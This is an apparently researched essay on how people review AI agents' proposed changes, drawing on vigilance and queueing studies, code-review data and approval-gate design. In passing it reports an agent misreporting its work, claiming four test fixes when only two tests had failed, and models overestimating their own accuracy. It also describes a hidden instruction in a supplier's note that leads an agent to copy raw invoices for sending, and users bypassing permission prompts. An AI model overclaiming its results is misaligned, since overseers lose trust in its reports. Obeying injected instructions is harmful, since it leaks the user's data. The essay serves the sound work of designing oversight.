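Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program watched for malfunctions. The program sometimes missed one, and the person then had to notice it. The program caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent program were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well.

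That last result is encouraging for persistent updates. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, also found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone who spends half an hour only reading proposed rules should do better than Anthropic's testers did.

This research doesn't quite show that people watch a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports a closely related experiment that compared a program that always caught 56% of malfunctions with one that always caught 87.5%. People monitored both about equally badly, because each program's consistency made them complacent. Research on rare events gives a stronger reason to expect people to review a better agent less well.

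### Why a better agent gets worse review

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

The standard explanation uses signal detection theory. Every request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold and rejects whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

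threshold = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)]

The threshold is measured from the average harmless request. *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *F* is the loss from rejecting a harmless request, and *M* is the loss from approving a harmful one. As *p* falls, the threshold rises, so the reviewer needs stronger grounds to reject a request.

Suppose *d*′ is 3, which gives the 7% miss rate from the classic experiment when half of the requests are harmful, and suppose the reviewer treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For 100,000 requests, the formula gives:

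| Harmful requests | Share of them missed | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7% | 3,300 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 510 |
| 100 | 79% | 79 |

This reviewer is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired, so they miss more only because the agent gives them less reason to be suspicious.

A better agent still does less harm here, but harmful approvals fall more slowly than harmful requests. When harmful requests fall by a factor of ten, from 10,000 to 1,000, the number approved falls by a factor of about four, from 2,200 to 510. A team that measured its reviewers while the agent was still poor, and assumed they would keep missing 22% of harmful requests, would expect 220 harmful approvals and get 510.

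The result depends heavily on how the reviewer weighs misses against false alarms. If the reviewer treats a missed harm as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% prevalence is the same as at 50% prevalence with equal weights, and the miss rate stays at 7%. Real people may weigh misses more heavily than false alarms, which would explain why they missed 30% at 1% prevalence and not 51%. But reviewers have to deal with every interruption themselves, while a bad refund rule harms the company or its customers.

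*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to report that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate. The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they were right. Reviewers of persistent updates seldom find out so quickly, so they might be affected less.

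A rival explanation emphasizes boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that is right, shorter review sessions should help more than reminders about the consequences of a miss.

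All of these experiments used images, and reading a refund rule is a different skill, so the size of the effect may be different for refund rules. The effect probably runs in the same direction, because the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision made on imperfect evidence.

### Reviewers of agents' code

The closest real-world evidence on persistent changes comes from programmers who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% across the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% across their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

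In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents' pull requests hadn't become shorter, either.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became habituated, meaning that they inspected the code less after a run of good experiences. They favour this over a justified rise in trust mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But the same pattern would appear if the code got better, since reviewers have less to say about good code. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approval counts also don't measure how many of the approved changes were harmful. The data are therefore consistent with both the low-prevalence effect and sensible behaviour by reviewers.

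### Showing what a request would do

A reviewer may pay close attention and still lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that 31 involved approval prompts that told the user too little. A prompt typically shows a command but not its effects. A command to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

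*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to have better information. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is wrong.

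Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
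| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, though they took about 17 seconds longer per decision and rejected a few more safe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Also spelling out the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the statistically adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a link across several steps, reviewers who saw the facts approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the consequence spelled out.

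Since half of the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use, and people would probably miss a larger share of them there, whichever display they used.

In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they had only a list of the agent's steps. An improved display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that it put a prominent green tick beside each requirement, including some the agent had not met.

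A persistent update affects future cases, and replaying old cases can show some of those effects. For example, the proposed refund rule could come with a list of last month's claims that it would have decided differently. The rule would be easier to review if the dented kettle box were on that list than if the reviewer had to imagine it.

### Smaller changes with better evidence

A reviewer can check a one-line rule more thoroughly than a rewritten set of instructions, which is a good reason to follow Warp and propose the smallest edit that covers the problem. But splitting a change too finely brings back the problem with single commands, because each piece can look harmless when the whole is not. For example, Zhang and colleagues found pairs of updates that were unsafe only in combination. So the reviewer should see one complete change at a time, along with the existing rules it affects.

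Agents rarely supply the evidence a reviewer needs unless someone asks for it. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested coding agents on ten small tasks, given either as an ordinary request or with a written contract that set out the goal, the files the agent could change and the evidence it had to return. The contract raised the share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated limitations from zero to 80%. No agent described the remaining risks until a stricter template required it, and then all of them did.

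Reviewers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the evidence as better in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worse in none. The contracts increased the agents' token use by 13% and their running time by 38%.

The reviewers were language models from the same family as the agents, so people might judge the reports differently. All 64 runs also produced correct work, so the experiment could not test whether better evidence helps a reviewer catch bad work. Better evidence may even make bad work harder to catch if a tidy report makes a bad change look careful. But in one case, an agent reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed. They could do so only because the report made a specific claim that they could check.

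### Planted test cases

A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting changes it knows are harmful, as Anthropic did with commands. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in airports, which projects false images of weapons into X-rays of travellers' bags, tells screeners when they have spotted one and identifies those who need more training.

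Planted cases may also improve detection by making targets seem less rare. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained one, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came more from making targets seem common than from the feedback.

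The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much this could help. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 proposed changes, of which 10 are harmful. At that prevalence, they would catch about five. Planting 100 more harmful changes would raise the prevalence to 10%, and they would catch about eight of the original ten. However, they would have 10% more changes to review and would wrongly reject about 13 good changes instead of one. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets worked, and they did increase false alarms.

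The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted display contained a T, they became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. So a team that plants only over-generous refund rules probably won't help its reviewers spot a rule that leaks customers' addresses. Adding a second reviewer may help as much as planting cases, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

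Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes more planted cases than a small team might expect. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The team also has to make sure a planted change never takes effect. In Anthropic's study, this was easy because only the text of the prompt was false. With a planted refund rule, the release system has to block the rule even after the reviewer approves it.

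## How a review queue becomes a risk

Most ways of helping reviewers catch more harm also take more of their time. Better information makes each decision slower, and every planted test case is one more change to read. Meanwhile, other proposed changes wait in the review queue. A little extra work can make that wait much longer, and the delay can itself cause harm.

### Waiting time and workload

Suppose proposals arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and a reviewer can decide on an average of μ a day. As long as μ is greater than λ, the average time from proposal to decision, including the review itself, is:

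*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

To derive the formula, let *L* be the average number of proposals in the queue, counting the one under review. On average, a new proposal has *L* others ahead of it and each review takes 1/μ days, so the average time to get through the queue, including the proposal's own review, is *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. By Little's law, a general result about queues, *L* = λ*W*. Substituting λ*W* for *L* gives μ*W* = λ*W* + 1, which rearranges to the formula.

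If a reviewer can handle 10 proposals a day and the agent makes 8, each proposal takes half a day on average from submission to decision. If the agent makes 23% more, or 9.84 a day, the average rises to 6.25 days.

| Proposals a day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
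| 9.84 | 98.4% | 6.25 days | 61.5 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The delay comes from randomness. If nothing arrives on Tuesday, the reviewer can't save the idle hours for Thursday, when 15 proposals come in. A reviewer with 20% of their time to spare soon catches up, but one with 1.6% to spare rarely does. If exactly ten proposals arrived every morning and each took exactly a tenth of a day, the average time from arrival to the end of review would be only 0.55 days, even though the reviewer was always busy.

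The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently, that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution, and that a single reviewer takes proposals in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a proposal and that the reviewer works no faster when the queue is long. If every review took the same time, the averages for 8 and 9.84 proposals a day would be 0.3 and 3.2 days instead of 0.5 and 6.25. Irregular bursts of proposals would make the wait longer.

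The formula gives a long-run average, which the queue may take years to reach. The queue settles over roughly 1/(√μ − √λ)² days, which is about 9 days at 8 proposals a day but about 1,550 days at 9.84. The team in the example would therefore see the wait rise slowly over months, with large swings, rather than jump to six days the following week. People could easily blame the increase on a holiday or a difficult week.

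The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers keep the same pace. Someone with 60 proposals waiting will tend to read faster, which keeps the queue short but probably lowers the catch rate.

### After companies adopted coding agents

The 23% in the example comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they analysed 300 million work events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which measures the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton worked out when each company first adopted agents and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how companies changed after adoption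 with how others changed over the same period.

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, gives the average time to merge a pull request as 7.03 days before agents and 10.48 days after. The main results were:

| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from submission to merging | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
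| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Rate of finishing tasks and major features | No statistically significant change |

The wait at the companies grew by half, while in the example it grows more than twelvefold. One reason is that the companies moved people into review. If the reviewer in the example had 14% more capacity, each proposal would take 0.64 days at 9.84 proposals a day, only 28% longer than before. The companies' reviewers may also have had more spare capacity at the start, and the 10.48 days include time the author spent fixing the code rather than waiting for a reviewer.

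The rise in pull requests sent back may matter as much as the rise in new pull requests. Suppose reviewers send back 10% of proposals each time, and the agent resubmits each one until it passes. Each proposal then needs 1/(1 − 0.1), or 1.11, reviews on average, so 8 proposals a day create 8.9 reviews. If the share sent back doubles to 20%, each proposal needs 1.25 reviews on average, and the same 8 proposals take up all 10 reviews that the reviewers can do in a day. The queue then grows without limit, even though the agent makes no more proposals than before. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a related effect, in which teams find more defects later and the repairs lengthen the review queue.

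Chen and Stratton attribute the lack of extra finished software to constraints later in production, chiefly review. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. An earlier version of the study, described by Jellyfish, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and also found no significant increase in finished features. Jellyfish's own data from that time showed pull requests moving faster. If features failed to increase even then, slow review can't be the only cause. Jellyfish suggested that companies might be giving AI mostly low-risk maintenance work, or that decisions about what to build were holding teams back.

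Companies also choose when to adopt agents, which can distort the comparison. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were already hiring more workers each month before Copilot launched. If companies that adopted agents early were also growing faster, some of the extra pull requests would have been opened without agents. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample had adopted agents, which leaves few late adopters to compare with.

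*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap in data on more than 100,000 developers. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarises its main result as a 180% rise in commits (saved sets of code changes) but only a 30% rise in releases by the time developers were using autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, if the two started out equally important and human effort stayed fixed, doubling AI's contribution would raise output by 21%, and no amount of extra AI could raise it by more than 26%.

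They also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Slow review can't explain the lack of increase in use, because people use apps after release.

Agents' changes also do not always wait longer than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that reviewers merged agents' pull requests faster on average, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. The difference was negligible by the study's own measure of effect size, and the average excludes pull requests that reviewers rejected or never got to.

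Some reported figures are much larger. Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work, reported in 2025 that high AI adoption was associated with 98% more pull requests and 91% longer reviews. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) correctly credits these figures to Faros, though people often attribute them to DORA, a research programme at Google. In newer Faros data, described in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the median time in review was 441.5% longer when an organisation's AI adoption was at its highest than when it was at its lowest. That comparison covers 22,000 developers, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed between the two periods. Chen and Stratton's 49% is probably the better guide.

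### More reviewers or fewer proposals

The team in the example would need to be able to review 11.84 proposals a day, 18% more than before, to get the wait back to half a day when 9.84 arrive daily. That extra capacity has to come from experienced reviewers. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 large companies and used the dates of contract reviews, set before Copilot existed, to separate its effect from other differences between companies. Among companies that those reviews led to adopt Copilot earlier, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Raymond and Dillon suggest that hiring fewer juniors could eventually limit the supply of senior people. If so, companies may find it harder to staff their review queues just as agents submit more proposals. The data end in June 2025, so they mostly cover assistants that complete a developer's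 code, not agents that work alone.

AI can take over some reviewing, but by March 2026 it had not taken over much. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's study used some form of AI review, yet AI wrote only 23% of the review comments. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up. The tools may still help, because the teams with the worst backlogs may be the keenest to adopt them.

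*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Demand for review outgrew capacity, and reviewers approved more changes without comment. But the share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, which is some evidence that lighter review did little damage there, although the company could revert only the faults it noticed.

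The other option is to reduce the number of proposals. GitHub reported more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026, and some open-source projects have responded by restricting who can submit one. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for.

A team that runs its own agent can do this more selectively by testing proposals before a person sees them. Tayebati and colleagues' replay tests rejected 383 of 803 rules. If a similar test rejected the same share of 9.84 daily proposals, about 5.1 would reach the reviewer, and each would take 0.2 days. Few other changes to the process would shorten the queue as much, though the test would also discard some good rules.

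### Approval by an outside board

A long wait could still be worthwhile if formal approval prevented failures. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps Report* examined whether it helps to have changes approved by people outside the team, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. It used a survey in which software workers described their own organisations' practices and results.

DORA found that organisations requiring approval from people far from a change delivered software more slowly. It found no evidence that they had a lower change fail rate, the share of released changes that cause a failure needing repair. DORA suggests that people at that distance may not understand a change's consequences. It also found support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, which is riskier.

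This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to stability problems by adding approvals. If organisations with fragile systems are the ones that set up boards, a board could prevent many failures and still leave its organisation with an ordinary change fail rate, and the survey would record no benefit. The answers are also self-reported, and someone frustrated by a board may judge its results harshly. The survey predates coding agents by several years.

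Still, a large benefit from outside boards should have left some trace, and DORA looked for one and found none. DORA does recommend human review, but by a colleague who checks each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early. For the refund agent, the outside board would be a head-office committee that meets monthly, and the colleague would be someone who handles returns every day. The colleague would probably spot the problem with the dented kettle box sooner, but might not have the authority to set refund policy.

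### Known faults stay live

While a good change waits for review, the fault it would fix keeps doing damage. Suppose the refund agent misclassifies 20 damaged items a day, and a rule that would correct this is in the queue. A half-day wait means 10 more wrong decisions, and a wait of 6.25 days means 125. Waiting does no harm if the reviewer is going to reject the rule, so the damage depends on how many of the proposals are good. The average wait also doesn't show how long urgent changes wait. If the reviewer takes proposals in order, an urgent repair can spend a week behind 60 adjustments to the agent's tone.

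The clearest real case is a backlog of software flaws found by AI. In 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported in May that Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Such flaws take about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

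The number of patches was low partly because of timing. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder may publish a flaw, and that period had only just begun for many of these. Some patches are also released without a public notice. But in June, the security company VulnCheck counted 168 findings that would reach the 90-day deadline within a month. VulnCheck also reviewed the first five months of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and found that the published data covered only a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the backlog maintainers have cleared since May.

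These maintainers had to confirm each flaw, write or check a repair and release it, which is much more work per item than approving a list of proposed refund rules. But waiting causes the same kind of harm, and the 90-day deadline makes it worse, because attackers also learn about any flaw that is still open when the finder publishes it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon, which would give attackers a better chance of finding the same flaws on their own.

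A surge in findings doesn't have to produce a backlog. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. It has paid staff for this work, which many open-source projects lack. Anthropic's scan raised the rate at which findings arrived (λ) for everyone, but only some could raise the rate at which they handled them (μ).

### Batches grow

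If every approval takes a week, people have a good reason to put several changes into one request. This may shorten the queue for a while, but each request is harder to read, and a fault found after release is harder to trace to the change that caused it.

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, and a team has 1,000 changes to release. If it releases them one at a time, it can expect 20 failures. If it releases them in batches of 20, each batch has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of containing at least one bad change, so about 17 of the 50 releases will fail. The change fail rate rises from 2% to 33%, although the changes are no worse and there are slightly fewer failures.

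Some of the link between large batches and high change fail rates, including in DORA's results, is therefore just arithmetic. The main harm comes after a failure, when the team has to decide what to undo. That is clear if it deployed a single change, but with a batch of 20 it has to look for the cause among 20 changes and the 190 pairs they form. The pairs matter because Zhang and colleagues found updates that were unsafe only together. The team could instead roll back the whole batch, but it would then lose 19 changes that were probably fine, including repairs that had already waited a week.

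A long queue has a similar effect even when nobody bundles anything. At 9.84 proposals a day, the average proposal arrives behind about 60 others. By the time the reviewer reads its test results, the agent may have dozens of new rules, so the results may not show how the change would affect the current agent. The team can rerun the tests just before release, but the reviewer will already have approved the change based on the old results.

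It is harder to tell how far review delays have enlarged batches. Pull requests grew by 154% in size in Faros AI's 2025 data, and Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI contained 18% more code on average. But AI makes it easy to write more code, so pull requests would probably have grown even without a queue. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that DORA's 2025 survey linked AI adoption to faster delivery and lower stability. Bigger batches would produce that pattern, but so would worse code or hurried review.

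### People go around the gate

People who find a gate too slow or annoying may stop using it. The best data come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask permission before many of its actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed altogether. Of all users, 62% had either used this bypass mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

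Others had written standing exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% had rules that allowed any command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a short Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

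A standing exception is more dangerous than one careless approval because it stays in the settings file and applies to every later command that matches. The person who writes it is probably tired of approving harmless test runs. The burden of approving actions one at a time can therefore lead to a lasting change in what the agent may do that nobody reviews.

Bypassing isn't always reckless, because a developer may run the agent in a sealed environment that it can't damage. Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from the rest, and Anthropic published them while promoting auto mode as a replacement for prompts. The figures are also better evidence about tedious approval than about slow approval, because prompts in Claude Code interrupt work rather than hold it in a queue for a week.

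Review queues show signs of the same behaviour. In Faros AI's newer data, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review at peak AI adoption. Some of that increase is because there were more pull requests, and some teams may have decided that certain changes don't need a reviewer. Deliberately exempting a change is different from merging it because nobody has got round to reviewing it. If a company's records treat both as part of a reviewed process, managers will believe that a person has checked changes that nobody has read.

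Easing one approval step can also overload the next. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, so its effect could be smaller. In the example, a 25% increase would raise the reviewer's load from 8 proposals a day to 10, the point at which the queue never stops growing.

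## Deciding which changes need a person

A team with a full review queue can shorten it by sending fewer changes to a person. To decide which changes to send, the team has to compare the harm that review prevents with the time it takes the reviewer and the delay it causes.

### A rule for when review pays

A proposed change that has passed the automated tests still has some chance *p* of being harmful, and a harmful change would cause a loss of *L*. If the change takes effect at once, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of harmful changes reduces the expected loss by *pdL*, to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

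The reviewer's time costs *c*. If the change would bring an average benefit of *b* a day, a wait of *w* days costs another *bw*. Review therefore pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *b* × *w*

Say the refund agent proposes a rule that has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the harm would cost $50,000. The reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes, the review costs $50, and the rule would bring in $100 a day but waits three days. Review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600 and costs $50 + 3 × $100 = $350, so the team should review the rule. Changing the values can reverse the answer:

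| What is different | Review saves | Review costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 | $350 | Yes |
| The catch rate is 13.6% | $136 | $350 | No |
| The wait is 6.25 days | $600 | $675 | No |
| Quick reversal limits the loss to $5,000 | $60 | $350 | No |
| The loss is $5 million and the catch rate is 13.6% | $13,600 | $350 | Yes |

The 13.6% is the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a planted command, and 6.25 days is the wait in the earlier queue example. If only one value changes, review is no longer worthwhile when the catch rate falls below 35%, the wait exceeds 5.5 days or the loss falls below about $29,000.

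Factories have for decades used a simpler version of this rule, which assumes a perfect inspector and no wait. Baudin (2017) describes it as a criterion that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every item if the share of defective items exceeds the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Otherwise, it should inspect none. In the refund example, the threshold would be $50/$50,000, or 0.1%, so a perfect and instant reviewer would be worth paying for even if the change were 20 times safer.

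Deming's criterion recommends reviewing either every item or none, because it treats each item separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors spread into its later actions, so each extra unreviewed action is more harmful than the last. With the paper's example values, if an agent's average harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of its actions, whereas Deming's criterion would have them review none. This model probably fits persistent updates better, because an agent can build new rules on a bad one.

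The rule also leaves out the cost of good changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the refund rule stays useful for 30 days, it is worth $3,000. A reviewer who rejects 10% of good changes then costs the team another $294 per review, bringing the total to $644, which is more than review saves. That rejection rate is not unusually high, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment rejected 14% of safe requests even with the best display.

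### What the rule gets wrong

Nobody knows *p* very well, including the agent. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model could act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Their thresholds for acting also varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B tended to act once its accuracy passed about 56%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. These are small models by current standards, but a team should still be wary of letting an agent estimate the risk of its own proposals.

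A track record is better evidence, though it needs many cases to be informative. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses an AI classifier to label each pull request as high or low risk. Low-risk ones can merge without a human reviewer. Vercel reverted none of the first 671 that did so, which puts the true revert rate between zero and 0.6%. With the refund example's other values, review would save at most $180 per change, so skipping it would be sensible. If a harmful change could cost $5 million, review might save anything from nothing to $18,000 per change, and 671 changes without a revert would be too few to decide whether to skip it. Reverts also count only the faults that someone noticed.

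Rare disasters make *L* just as hard to estimate. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful changes cost $1,000 each, and the other costs $4.9 million. The average is still about $50,000, but only one change in 5,000 is a disaster. A team that had released 500 changes would have seen about ten harmful ones, with a 90% chance that none was a disaster. In that case, the team would conclude that *L* is $1,000 and that review saves $12.

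The catch rate has to be the rate for changes that pass the automated tests, because only those reach the reviewer. For the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, the catch rate was only about 5%. At that rate, reviewing the refund rule would save about $50.

The catch rate also depends on how much else the team sends to the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. In a set of 125 difficult actions, sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of the actions let through 42%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. But they show how the rule can miss a cost when a team applies it to one change at a time. Suppose 30 minor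 changes a week tire the reviewer enough to lower the catch rate on ten important ones from 60% to 50%. Each important review then saves $100 less, so reviewing the minor changes costs an extra $1,000.

Turan also had three AI personas label the same actions. The pragmatic one labeled 87 of them safe and the cautious one labeled 45 safe, so people may disagree about what counts as harmful before they estimate how likely harm is.

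Approval has purposes besides catching errors. If the agent refuses a customer's claim, the customer can reasonably ask who chose the policy, and "it passed the tests" is a poor answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated checks to direct people's attention but leaving the verdict to a named person. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a consistent and documented process, not necessarily review by a colleague. It adds that its classifier leaves a written rationale for every change, whereas 52% of approvals under mandatory review had no documentation. That is a fair point about records, but neither a written rationale nor a signature from a manager who had no time to read a refund policy means that someone entitled to set the policy has considered and approved it.

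### Sorting by reversibility, reach and novelty

Few teams can estimate all six values for every change, so they sort changes by features that are easier to see. Reversibility and reach indicate how large the loss could be, and novelty indicates how uncertain *p* is.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, has an agent ask a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Unlike the cost rule, this one requires approval for an irreversible action even when the probability of a loss is small, which protects against disasters that the team has not yet seen. The drawback is that a person has to confirm every email, because sending one is irreversible.

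According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, new access permissions and changes to live systems by default. Anthropic's configuration guide divides blocks into soft and hard denials. A user can clear a soft denial by asking for the exact action, but can't clear a hard denial, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside destination, with any request. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

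If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Repeated blocks suggest that the classifier lacks context or that the agent is looking for a way around it, and a person can better judge which. However, approving the next action turns auto mode back on, so a tired user can end the extra scrutiny with one click. A team could treat persistent updates similarly by suspending automatic approval for an agent whose last three proposed rules failed their tests.

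Salesforce limits the reach of automated changes by limiting their size. Its workflow for improving a skill-writing tool can make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines per cycle. According to Sechdeva, any regression in the tests stops the cycle, and a person reviews whatever passes. The cap keeps each review short, but line count is a poor measure of how much harm a change can do, because an instruction as consequential as "refund in full if the customer mentions damage" takes only one line.

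Salesforce already lets some changes merge without human review, including changes to test datasets and bot configurations. *Autonomous PR Management*, by timetobuildbob, describes an agent that merges some of its own code, but a person must review changes to bot configurations and instruction files because they affect every future session. That policy seems safer for configurations. Test datasets deserve at least as much caution, since a bad change to them can weaken the checks on every later change.

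Meta sorts changes on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has merged more than 331,000 code changes. Many come from an AI tool that follows preset prompts for jobs such as removing unused code. A prompt qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have seldom rejected or reverted them. Each change must then rank among the safest 20% or 50%, depending on the prompt's record, and pass an AI review. A person always reviews code covered by US financial-reporting law.

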